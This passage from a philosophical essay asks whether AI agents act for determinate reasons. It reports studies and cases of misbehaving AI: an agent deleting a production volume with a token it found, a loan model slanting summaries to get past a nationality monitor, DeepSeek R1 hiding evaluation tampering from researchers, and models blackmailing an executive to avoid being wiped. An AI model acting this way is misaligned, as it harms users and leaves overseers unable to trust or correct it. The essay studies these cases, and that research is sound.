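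- His beliefs and desires should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought that these constraints would leave little open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he was content to leave unsettled whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to brief temporal slices of rabbits. But he denied that two interpretations could meet all six constraints perfectly and still ascribe radically different beliefs and desires. If someone produced such a pair, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. The weakness of this reply is that it could be used to dismiss almost any counterexample to determinacy.

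Lewis (1983) later says, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that if several interpretations tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that those interpretations conflict. We can still ascribe to Karl whatever they agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them ascribes.

The postscript also changes the theory so that the best interpretation of Karl is the one that works best for his kind. For example, a state of a defective calculator may count as storing a certain number because that state does so in other calculators of the same model. If it is unclear which kind Karl belongs to, that adds another source of indeterminacy. For an AI agent, the relevant kind might be copies of the same model, all language models, or all agents, including humans. *Of Mice and Madmen* objects that, because Lewis relies on populations, anyone can probably be interpreted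 as having any coherent set of beliefs and desires. If so, the theory needs repair, because it would make human attitudes as indeterminate as those of any machine.

### An argument for indeterminacy in AI agents

These four philosophers were not writing about language-model agents, but their work suggests the following argument about such agents, which none of them made.

1. A reason-giving explanation of an action is determinately true only if some fact about the agent selects the reason it cites over rival reasons.
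2. The only candidates for this fact are the agent's stated reasoning, its internal computation and its dispositions.
3. When an AI agent acts, either none of these selects a reason or they select conflicting ones.
4. When they conflict, nothing privileges one of them over the others.
5. Therefore, no reason-giving explanation of an AI agent's action is determinately true.

Two reasons are rivals here if they cannot both be the agent's reason. Reasons that operated together are not rivals, and an explanation that cites both can be determinately true.

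Davidson would object to premise 1 as it stands. He thought that nobody had explained, except trivially, what sort of thing makes a sentence true. On his view, "Karl believes that snow is white" is true if Karl believes it, and to add that some fact makes it true explains nothing. But he also wanted objective grounds for choosing between conflicting hypotheses, and one can restate the premise in terms of such grounds. Even then, the premise would fail if one explanation were true and its rivals false although every fact about the agent fitted them all equally well. Lewis rules this out by assuming that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe.

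Premise 2 fails if there is another source of relevant facts. Davidson suggests one, since he held that the contents of people's thoughts depend partly on how they learned their words. If this is true of AI agents, whether an internal state represents the staging environment may depend on the model's training history as well as its present computation and dispositions. The instructions a developer gave the agent might also help determine what it was trying to do.

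Experiments can test premise 3. If an agent's stated reasoning, computation and dispositions all supported the same reason for even one well-studied action, the premise would be false as a claim about every AI action, and its defender could claim only that it holds for some or most of them. The premise also does not account for the possibility that the candidates together determine a reason when none does so alone. In the imagined deletion, the agent's dispositions ruled out removing a credential as its reason but left open whether it acted to finish quickly or to tidy up storage. Its internal computation could settle which.

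Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that behaviour is weak evidence of what a language model believes. Researchers can offer a person a choice of bets to find out which of two claims they think more likely, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and alter every value inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model relies on it in producing its output. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a broader programme for reading a system's attitudes from its internals. If such work identified a belief-like state that led to the deletion, that would count against premise 3. If the work fails, the state may still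 exist undetected, which would be a case of underdetermination.

Causalists and followers of Anscombe both reject premise 4. Causalists privilege whatever actually produced the action, while followers of Anscombe privilege the agent's own understanding of it. A defender of the premise has to say that neither theory is uniquely right about AI agents. Perhaps the best defence is that people developed the concept of a reason in order to deal with one another. Since what humans say, think and tend to do usually fits together, the concept never had to include a ranking of the candidates. But this defence may show only that "Why did the agent do it?" is ambiguous. In that case, a questioner can get a determinate answer by specifying whether she means the cause of the action or the agent's understanding of it.

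Even if all four premises are true, we can follow Lewis's more cautious suggestion and accept whatever the conflicting candidates have in common, which might include the claim that the agent meant PocketOS no harm. Only premise 3 is specifically about AI, so someone who finds the same conflicts in a human action should draw the same conclusion about the human.

### Planning or reflex

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to evaluate tools that detect strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Evaluating such a tool requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the labels depend on what the model believes and wants. For the models of 2025, they considered this difficult at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst.

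Their explanation starts from how we interpret animals. If we know any two of what an animal wants, believes and does, we can often work out the third. We usually have a fair idea of what animals want, so we can infer their beliefs from their actions. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and the beliefs shift with the prompt. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, and they think its belief about its identity had probably changed. A model that only converses also takes no actions that could contradict its words, so Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be better subjects.

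More evidence can sometimes rule out an explanation. In one test, a user told the model Gemma 3 that a correct answer to a biology question would help to build a weapon, and asked it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, which looks like deception, but then added that it had done so to obstruct the user. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to say so. It seems more likely that Gemma was refusing while still following the instruction to reply with a letter.

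Their example of a loan-summary model is harder. Farquhar and colleagues had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. The model summarised a loan application, and a second copy of it read the summary and decided whether to approve the loan. The training data were deliberately biased so that the model received more reward for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decision.

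The model may have chosen critical words in order to pass on the applicant's nationality without the monitor noticing. In that case, it had a reason for slanting the summary, and the slant was deceptive in the strategic sense. Or training may have given it a reflex to write more harshly about certain nationalities, with no awareness of why. Both explanations fit the summaries. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training environment was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could tell. They also mention an earlier study which found that a simple mechanism triggered an apparently complex behaviour.

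They recommend changing the model's circumstances to change its beliefs, then checking whether its behaviour changes too. They compare this to testing a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining in front of an obviously sceptical owner, it has probably learned a habit and is not trying to mislead anyone. One could similarly tell the loan model that the monitor was switched off, or that the second copy would ignore the tone of the summary. In either case, a planner would have less reason to slant its wording, whereas a reflex would probably persist. But if the wording stayed the same, the model might also be a planner that did not believe what it was told, so the evidence would still underdetermine the explanation. Experimenters would then have to vary the message or examine the internal computation.

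The loan model's case would be indeterminate only if the model resembled Ella. Suppose its wording responded to some changes in the monitor and not to others, without any obvious pattern. One investigator might describe it as a planner with a few strange beliefs, another might describe it as a reflex with a few exceptions, and both descriptions might predict its summaries equally well. Dennett would then say that no fact decides between them. Smith and colleagues might have to agree, because they adopt his view that a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief helps to predict what it does. The answer would matter more than in the keycard case, because it determines whether the model was deceiving anyone. But nobody has shown that the loan model behaves like this. If it turns out to have a reflex, the question about its reason has a determinate answer, namely that it had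 no reason for slanting the summaries.

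## Whether AI agents act for reasons, and which entity acts

Some philosophers believe that language models never have reasons for what they do, just as the loan model had none if its slant was a reflex. In their view, anyone who asks for what reason an agent deleted a volume is wrongly assuming that it had one.

These philosophers mostly had chatbots or simpler systems in mind. An agent that runs commands and sees what happens may be a different matter.

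### Arguments that language models have no reasons

"Explainable AI" is a set of techniques for explaining the outputs of models that are too complicated to follow step by step. Schmidt and Baum, among others, have explored whether such explanations could give a system's reasons, which would help people decide whether to accept its recommendations. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that they cannot under either of the two main kinds of theory of reason explanation. Causal and dispositional theories require the system to treat a consideration as counting in favour of its decision, and it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to that. Interpretive theories require an explanation to show what the decision-maker saw as good about the decision. This makes sense only if the decision-maker has beliefs and concerns that we can recognise,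 and Graff thinks black-box models do not.

Graff discusses classification. If a model labels a loan application "high risk", nothing in that output suggests what the model might have been trying to achieve. An agent's actions give an interpreter more evidence. The agent at PocketOS had a task, met an obstacle, searched for a token and used it, and we can easily say what would have seemed good about the deletion to something that wanted to finish the task. The interpretive half of Graff's argument is therefore much weaker for agents. The causal half still applies, because those actions don't explain what it is for a network to treat a consideration as a reason. But this shows only that an explanation is needed, not that none exists, and Hieronymi could say little about what such treatment involves even in humans.

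Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, goes further. Keshet's main topic is moral responsibility, but the argument would also rule out acting for reasons. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet calls the person's kind of aboutness intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and holds that language models have only the derived kind because they learn statistical relations among tokens. Keshet also argues that models do not regard their outputs as their own, and that selecting each token at random makes the output vary without making it anybody's choice. Models that reason in text before answering may generate several candidate answers, but they select one by its likelihood, its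 consistency with the others or an external score, which Keshet considers statistical selection rather than deliberation.

Keshet is right that the random draw is not an agent's reason for deleting a volume. But a defender of reasons would look at what made deletion probable, and at whether deletion would become less probable if the agent learned that the volume held production data. Keshet's description of training, in which models learn from existing text and sampling plays no part until they are in use, is also out of date for agents. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from actions it has sampled itself.

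Giving an agent tools does not obviously answer the main argument. An agent that lists a company's storage volumes is in contact with something besides text, but a thermostat also responds to its surroundings and acts on them, and few people think that a temperature means anything to a thermostat. According to Keshet, neither successful prediction of a system's behaviour nor the right pattern of inputs and outputs shows that the system has beliefs of its own, so it is hard to see what an agent could do to meet this standard. Dennett, who thinks that a belief is a real pattern in behaviour, would reject the standard. Their dispute is about what a belief is, so they could agree about everything an agent did and still disagree about whether it had beliefs.

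Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions that would give their words meaning. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The intention need not be explicit. It is enough that her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the equipment, led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even this kind of intention. The software that turns text into numbers gives "bat" the same code in both senses, and nothing in the codes indicates that they represent language rather than, say, sequences of amino acids. They say that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict a token.

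The point about codes holds only for the first step of the computation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each layer of the network then revises the numbers for a word in light of the words before it. "Bat" can therefore have different values after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. An internal state that stands for one sense of the word and leads to the output looks rather like what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

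Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer a different reply. Models sometimes use a new name for a new thing, so they cannot simply be passing on a reference that some human established. For example, an agent might create a folder, invent a name for it and use that name an hour later to find it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that beliefs, desires and intentions explain such behaviour more easily than the details of the software do. For an interpretivist, this is direct evidence that the model has these states. They also think that anyone who considers interpretivism even somewhat likely should become more confident that models have them, though someone who firmly rejects interpretivism will not be persuaded.

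Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is about meaning, and an action can have a reason without meaning anything, as when a dog digs to get at a bone. Railway's software ran the delete command regardless of what, if anything, the agent meant by it. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, an agent's chain-of-thought cannot state its reason for acting, because the sentences have no meaning until somebody interprets them. But the agent's internal computation and dispositions could still give it a reason.

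### Frankish's chat game

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) deliberately adopts the kind of theory most generous to language models. On this "shallow" theory, which he takes largely from Dennett, a system has a belief if ascribing the belief helps to predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked where the bride was that day, whether Balzac was in Rome, and which town an admirer of Balzac should visit to see where he was married. ChatGPT's answers were consistent, and Frankish thinks one could have predicted them only by ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

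Acting for a reason also requires a desire, and Frankish argues that chatbots are "conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires. People inform and advise each other because they have needs that they cannot meet alone. A chatbot has no needs, so there is no basis for supposing that it wants to inform anyone. Frankish compares it to a chess computer, which we can interpret as wanting to play chess and believing that a certain move is good, but not as enjoying the competition. He proposes that a chatbot wants to play the "chat game", a one-player game in which the player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On this account, ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it wanted to play this game and believed that saying so was a good move. Chatbots therefore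 perform only one type of intentional action.

If this is right, "Why did the chatbot say that?" has a determinate answer, but one that always ends the same way. A chatbot that told a user a falsehood would have made a poor move or, if the session's instructions called for fiction, a good one. It would not have been trying to deceive the user, however convincing the falsehood was.

Frankish argues that humans, unlike chatbots, are not only playing the chat game, because what they say is connected with a vast amount of other behaviour, and we need to ascribe a wider range of desires to predict all of it. He notes that the chat game has no non-verbal moves. Tool-using agents do make non-verbal moves, at least in the sense that their text has effects outside the conversation. For example, an agent writes that it will fix a failing test, edits a file, runs the test and edits the file again. To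 predict the second edit, we have to ascribe to the agent a desire for the test to pass. By Frankish's standard, then, agents have more desires than chatbots.

He could reply that an agent plays a larger game, in which the aim is to complete tasks, and that it wants the test to pass only because this is a move in that game. He allows chatbots such instrumental desires. But if agents can have them too, "to clear the mismatch" is a good reason for deleting a volume, just as "to win the bishop" is a good reason for moving a knight. The reply would exclude a deeper motive, such as resentment of PocketOS, but only as long as the simpler interpretation predicted the agent's behaviour equally well.

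The ability to check things also matters. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a simple chatbot cannot look in a pot to see whether it is full of water, which is one reason for caution in saying that it believes the pot is full. He thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as systems gain capabilities. An agent with access to a hosting account can look up what a volume contains. So when the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed and not checked, the distinction was at least a real one for an agent of its kind.

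### Defences of fuller attitudes

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the most ambitious position, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They then add general principles about how mental capacities go together: whatever answers questions knows things, whatever knows things has beliefs, and whatever acts has intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT has a full set of beliefs, desires and intentions. They object to starting from the mechanism instead, as in the argument that a model is "just" a next-word predictor and therefore cannot believe anything.

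Opponents will dispute the observations. Frankish denies that chatbots advise or assert anything, so he would say that ChatGPT only appears to make suggestions. Moving to agents helps Cappelen and Dever less than one might expect. Nobody disputes that the PocketOS agent deleted a volume, but the script that Kaya and colleagues wrote also deleted data, and the script had no intentions. To show that the agent acted for a reason, Cappelen and Dever would need a richer description, such as "the agent tried to fix a mismatch", and "tried" already implies that it had an aim. The description is natural, which gives it some support but gives a sceptic little reason to accept it.

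Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models meet the conditions set by existing theories of the mind. They first consider whether models represent the world at all, and they think the evidence that they do is strong. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Those researchers then trained a separate program to read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal values, and the program was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. The model had learned to keep track of the board because this helped it predict moves. This is also a reply to Keshet, since it shows how training on prediction can produce states that carry information about something other than word patterns, though it does not show that those states mean anything to the model.

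Goldstein and Levinstein leave open the second part, whether models have stable enough tendencies to act for us to credit them with beliefs and desires. They are impressed by coding agents, which divide a goal into parts, write a plan, follow it and revise it when a test fails. But they list three complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and an agent's behaviour may result from a mix of influences (original training, later training, the developer's instructions, the user's request) with no clear order of priority.

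The first two complications do not seem to prevent an agent from having a reason. An employee who files a report because her manager asked for it has a reason, and so does a man with severe amnesia who opens a window to let in air. Some agents now keep notes from one session to the next. The patchwork is a bigger problem, because if the agent deleted the volume partly because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks and partly because an instruction discouraged it from bothering the user, there may be no single set of desires that makes sense of the deletion.

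Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two answers. One is that each session is a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a session playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another session is writing. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the variation, and that the model often says things it does not believe. For the PocketOS deletion, the first answer suggests that the agent acted to clear the mismatch, and the second that it did so ultimately to please Crane. One agent could have acted for both reasons, but the two answers imply different numbers of agents.

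### Quasi-beliefs

One can also decline to take sides. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes that it is raining if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it is raining. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Saying that an agent quasi-believed the volume belonged to staging therefore leaves open whether it believed anything.

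The notion of quasi-belief lets engineers discuss what an agent took a file to be without first settling the philosophy of mind. But Chalmers says that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has quasi-beliefs. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that this groups language models with far simpler machines. He also thinks the term becomes much less useful if an instruction to play a villain can instantly reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. Chalmers answers worries about instability by saying that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for interpretation to begin.

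By extension, we could say that an agent's quasi-reason is the consideration it acted on, according to the best interpretation of its behaviour. Asking "For what quasi-reason did it delete the volume?" would then require few assumptions, and Keshet would have no cause to object. But the question might still lack a determinate answer. Two interpretations of the loan model might fit its behaviour equally well, and calling the model's attitudes "quasi" would not help us choose between them. Because quasi-beliefs depend only on how a system behaves, a discovery about the model's internal computation could help us choose only by helping to predict what the model would do in other situations.

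### Which entity acted

So far "the agent" has meant whatever deleted the volume, but more than one entity could fit that description. When a person acts, we can usually tell who did it by finding the body that moved. With a language model, the candidates include the network, the character it produces, the individual session and a larger system that includes several models.

The name "Claude Opus 4.6" refers to a set of numbers that exists in many copies, which complicates the natural first choice of the network as the agent. Frankish notes that an abstract model has no causal power of its own. He assumes that the agent is a physical copy running on a server, though he allows that there may be a case for counting each chat session separately. Chalmers, who examines the options in more detail, rejects the numbers because they compute nothing by themselves. He considers the hardware a poor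 candidate because one machine serves many conversations and one conversation may move between machines. He also rejects a running copy of a particular model, because a company can switch models during a conversation without the user's conversational partner seeming to disappear. He settles on the thread, a series of computing steps in which each step inherits the conversation's history from the one before.

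Congdon replies that one could in principle switch models at every token and still get coherent text, and concludes that if threads exist, they exist at the level of single tokens. That level is too fine for explaining actions. A delete command consists of many tokens, so if each token had its own author, nobody would have issued the command. An agent that can act for a reason must last at least as long as the action, whatever we decide about conversation partners.

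Sometimes the relevant unit is larger than a thread. Suppose that in the loan experiment, the copy of the model that decided on loans turned down an applicant because the other copy's summary was critical. That is an ordinary reason, and the deciding copy may have had no information about nationality, whatever influenced the summary's wording. If we ask why the pair disadvantaged people of certain nationalities, the answer may be that training rewarded this, which is a cause and not a reason. An answer for one copy need not be true of the other or of both together.

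### The persona selection model

The character is the least familiar of these candidates. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, because the text it learns to predict comes from many kinds of people, real and fictional. Later training selects one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, and refines it. They say that when we talk to an AI assistant, we are dealing with the Assistant, which is roughly like a character in a story that the network writes. Anthropic's short summary, *The persona selection model*, mentions that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to employees in person, wearing a blazer and tie, which is odd for a program to say but normal for a character modelled on people.

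Some experiments support this picture. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters. The stories gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, yet the characters' traits could transfer to it. This suggests that a network uses some of the same internal resources to represent people in stories and to produce the Assistant. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tests how far models express assigned characters. A classifier tried to identify which of 43 personas had written a single post or comment. It was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance, and 50.8% of the time for text from Google's Gemma alone. A single network can therefore write in recognisably different characters. This doesn't show that the characters have different motives, because the classifier measured only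 their voice.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats personas as possible owners of beliefs and values because they are stable and recognisable across contexts. It also hypothesises that a single direction in a network's activations can shape behaviour in most contexts. If so, investigators could look for a persona inside the network as well as in its text.

If the Assistant is a character, a question about its reasons can have two compatible answers. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she was unfaithful, but Shakespeare had him kill her because he was writing a tragedy. Similarly, the Assistant might have deleted a volume to clear a mismatch, while the network produced the delete command because training had made such commands likely in such situations. The comparison is imperfect because Shakespeare had reasons, while the network may have only causes. The deletion also destroyed real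 data, which a fictional character's decision does not normally do.

The comparison also suggests a new source of indeterminacy, though Marks and colleagues do not need to accept it. Fictional characters are incomplete: there is no fact about Othello's shoe size, because the play does not mention it and nothing else could settle it. If an agent's reasons were simply a character's reasons, and the text never indicated whether the Assistant was clearing a mismatch or tidying up, there might be no fact about its reason either. But the Assistant is less incomplete than Othello, because researchers can run the network again with altered circumstances and see what the Assistant does.

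### DeepSeek R1 and the previous instance

A 2026 experiment shows how much a model's honesty can depend on which entity it is told has acted. Researchers gave DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, a simple mathematics test. The files included a note in which a "previous instance" of the model said it had made the questions artificially easy to prevent an accurate assessment of whether models could be used in autonomous weapons. At the end, the researchers asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and counted a plain "no" as deception. R1 deceived them in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note instead attributed the tampering to a developer acting as a whistleblower. No other model in the comparison showed so large a drop.

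The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the deception. R1 had not merely overlooked the note or thought it irrelevant, because it concealed the tampering in only one run out of 86 when the previous instance had done it for fun. R1 also did not trust the developer's note much less than the previous instance's, expressing doubt about the developer's in 16.6% of runs and the previous instance's in 12.2%. In its chain-of-thought, R1 often argued that it was the same model as the previous instance, shared its values and should therefore act consistently with its decision. The researchers concluded that a wish to be consistent with itself drove the deception, though this depended partly on the wording of the note. The rate of deception fell considerably when they removed the sentence "I hope you understand why I did this", and also when they replaced it with an invitation to R1 to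 make its own decision.

Suppose we ask why R1 answered "no" in one of these runs. If the agent is the session, it concealed what somebody else had done. It had no memory of the tampering and learned of it from a file, so its reason was roughly that another agent with the same values had thought the tampering right, which looks like loyalty. If the agent is the character, which appears in every session as Othello appears in every performance, it concealed what it took to be its own earlier act, and its reason was to stand by that decision. We would judge an accomplice and a culprit differently, even though the session and the character produced the same word after the same chain-of-thought.

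If the agent is the network, it is odd to ask why it answered "no" in a single run, since the same network reported the tampering in more than half of the runs. A better question is why it conceals tampering so much more often when the note comes from a previous instance, which the experiment partly answers. Finally, we could treat the instances that wrote and read the note as members of one group, like employees who never meet but carry out the same plan. The group's reason would be to keep models out of weapons, even if the member who answered "no" cared mainly about consistency.

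R1's reasoning depends on one of these choices. "We are the same model" is true of the network. But on Chalmers's account, the two instances are still not the same quasi-agent, because no conversation history connects them. A notes file is a kind of memory, though, and might make the case less clear. The researchers had actually written the note, and there was no previous instance, so if R1 acted out of loyalty or consistency, it acted on a false belief, as Othello did.

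These answers do not contradict each other, because they are about different things. The question of why "R1" lied is ambiguous unless it specifies the session, the character, the network or a group, and specifying one may be enough to give it a determinate answer. It would not be enough if, within one session, R1's wish for consistency and its objection to weapons each explained the "no" equally well. In the experiment, though, R1 rarely concealed tampering that the previous instance had done for fun, and rarely concealed tampering by a developer who objected to weapons. This is some reason to think that both mattered, and the session may have had two reasons that worked together.

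## Chain-of-thought as the source of the agent's reasons

DeepSeek R1 expressed a wish for consistency in its chain-of-thought, and the natural reading is that this was its reason for denying that it had noticed the tampering. Whether that is right depends on how the text a model writes is related to what it does next.

### Why the text looks like deliberation

A model writes its chain-of-thought before it acts, so the text cannot be an excuse invented afterwards, as an agent's later account of itself can be. The model also computes its action partly from the text, since every token it writes becomes part of its input. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the token sequence carries over from one token to the next. Anything else the model computes while choosing a token is lost unless it can compute it again from the sequence. If an agent works out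 that a volume holds an outdated credential, and this affects a command it issues five hundred tokens later, then it either wrote something that carried the point forward or worked the point out again from the same input.

A chain-of-thought also consists of sentences, many of which state considerations. A consideration is something one can put in a "that" clause, such as "that the volume holds an outdated credential". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers compares chain-of-thought to human thinking out loud and calls it in a sense "pre-interpreted", because nobody has to translate numerical values into claims first. Chain-of-thought therefore suits theories such as Hieronymi's, on which an agent's reasons are the considerations that settled what to do.

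Levy and colleagues nevertheless warn against reading the text as an explanation. They ask us to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing our memory every ten seconds, with time to add only one word before each loss. We would write down what we needed to continue, which might leave out most of our calculations and include abbreviations that a visitor would misread. Their other example is a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, working out each number from the earlier ones. The program needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but a reader can't tell from them which calculation it performed. A different program could add 10 to every number it wrote down and subtract it again at the end, and a reader who took the numbers literally would be wrong about all of them.

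These examples show that a text can cause an action without stating the reason for it, but not that models write in a private code. Some evidence suggests that models respond to the ordinary meaning of their sentences. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted false steps into models' reasoning. When a model then gave a wrong answer, it tended to reuse words from the false step, which suggests that it had relied on the step's content.

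### Reasoning, evidence or rationalisation

The claim that the chain-of-thought gives the agent's reasons can mean that the text is the agent's reasoning, just as long division on paper is the calculation itself and not a report of it. A weaker claim is that the text is evidence of reasoning inside the network. Like a diary, it could then be accurate even if writing it had no effect on what the agent did. Sceptics claim that the text is a rationalisation, meaning that the consideration the model wrote down played no part in its action.

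*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes chain-of-thought as computation from chain-of-thought as rationalisation, and adds that a model that relies on its text may also use reasoning it never writes down. Different claims may therefore be right about different runs, or about different parts of the same run.

Some experiments seem to favour the sceptic. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how small reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. They trained a simple classifier to predict a model's decision from its internal values before it had written any reasoning. The classifier scored over 90% in all four combinations of model and benchmark, on a measure where 50% is chance. They then altered the internal values to push models towards the opposite decision, which worked in up to 79% of examples. In one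 example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the model had only a tool for setting the volume. Normally it explained that it could not play music. After the alteration, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for text that a model writes when it already has its answer. Such text need not be rationalisation. If a woman sees rain, picks up an umbrella at once and then says she is taking it because of the rain, she has given her true reason. Likewise, if a model settles on a tool call before it writes, the text did not produce that decision, but it may still be accurate evidence of the reasoning that did. We can call the "Baby Shark" text a rationalisation only because we know the researchers' alteration made the difference. In ordinary runs we don't know what made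 the difference, so we need a test.

### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what caused its output. To measure it, researchers need to know the cause independently of that reasoning, so they usually introduce an influence themselves.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They gave models similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The feature changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their reasoning. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* ("CoT" means chain-of-thought) says this refutes the simplest picture, in which the question produces the reasoning text and that text alone produces the answer.

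In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. This happened in 10,276 runs, and the share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models least often acknowledged a hint that they had given the suggested answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%) and most often acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer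 key (79.4%).

R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, and the language model he used as a judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same runs raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the test, and the only secure finding is the qualitative one that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

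Agents can be influenced by more than the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. All 15 were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer when the evidence came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. They were also less likely to do so when they had to infer the leaning from raw material such as emails than when a summary stated it.

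Gema and colleagues counted only stated decisions to tailor the answer to the user's preference, not mere mentions of that preference. This criterion is closer to what an explanation in terms of reasons needs, because a model can mention a fact without acting on it. However, the answers matched the user's preference in only 43 to 58% of the runs they analysed, depending on the condition. Some of those matches may have been coincidences, in which case the model had no decision to report.

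Even a hint that clearly changed the answer may not have been the model's reason for it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling a chain-of-thought unfaithful when it omits a hint, since this assumes that a network's computation could be neatly converted into a step-by-step story. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) reply in more detail in *Thought Branches*. They took 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion had swayed a model, and for each chose a chain-of-thought that did not mention the professor. They copied the beginning of each chain-of-thought into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times. The more they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have affected many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider (models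 with a hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often).

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and consider it genuine but biased. If so, the considerations in the text can be the model's reasons even though the hint made them seem convincing. Similarly, a bias towards items on the right can make an item seem better to the person choosing it.

### Removing a sentence and continuing

Hint experiments test for influences that are missing from the chain-of-thought. Researchers use resampling to find out whether a sentence in the chain-of-thought affected what the model did. They cut the text just before the sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare what it does with what it did when the sentence was there.

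Macar and colleagues applied this to a blackmail scenario adapted from one Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, plans to wipe it and replace it with a system that has different priorities. It also learns that Johnson is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair to stop the wipe. In runs that ended in blackmail, the models' reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which reads like a frank statement of motive.

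The researchers took 20 such runs from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. One difficulty was that a model may make the same point again a few lines later. They therefore kept resampling until nothing similar to the deleted sentence S appeared in the rest of the text, and measured the importance of S as

D_KL[ p(action | S and anything similar absent) ‖ p(action | S present) ]

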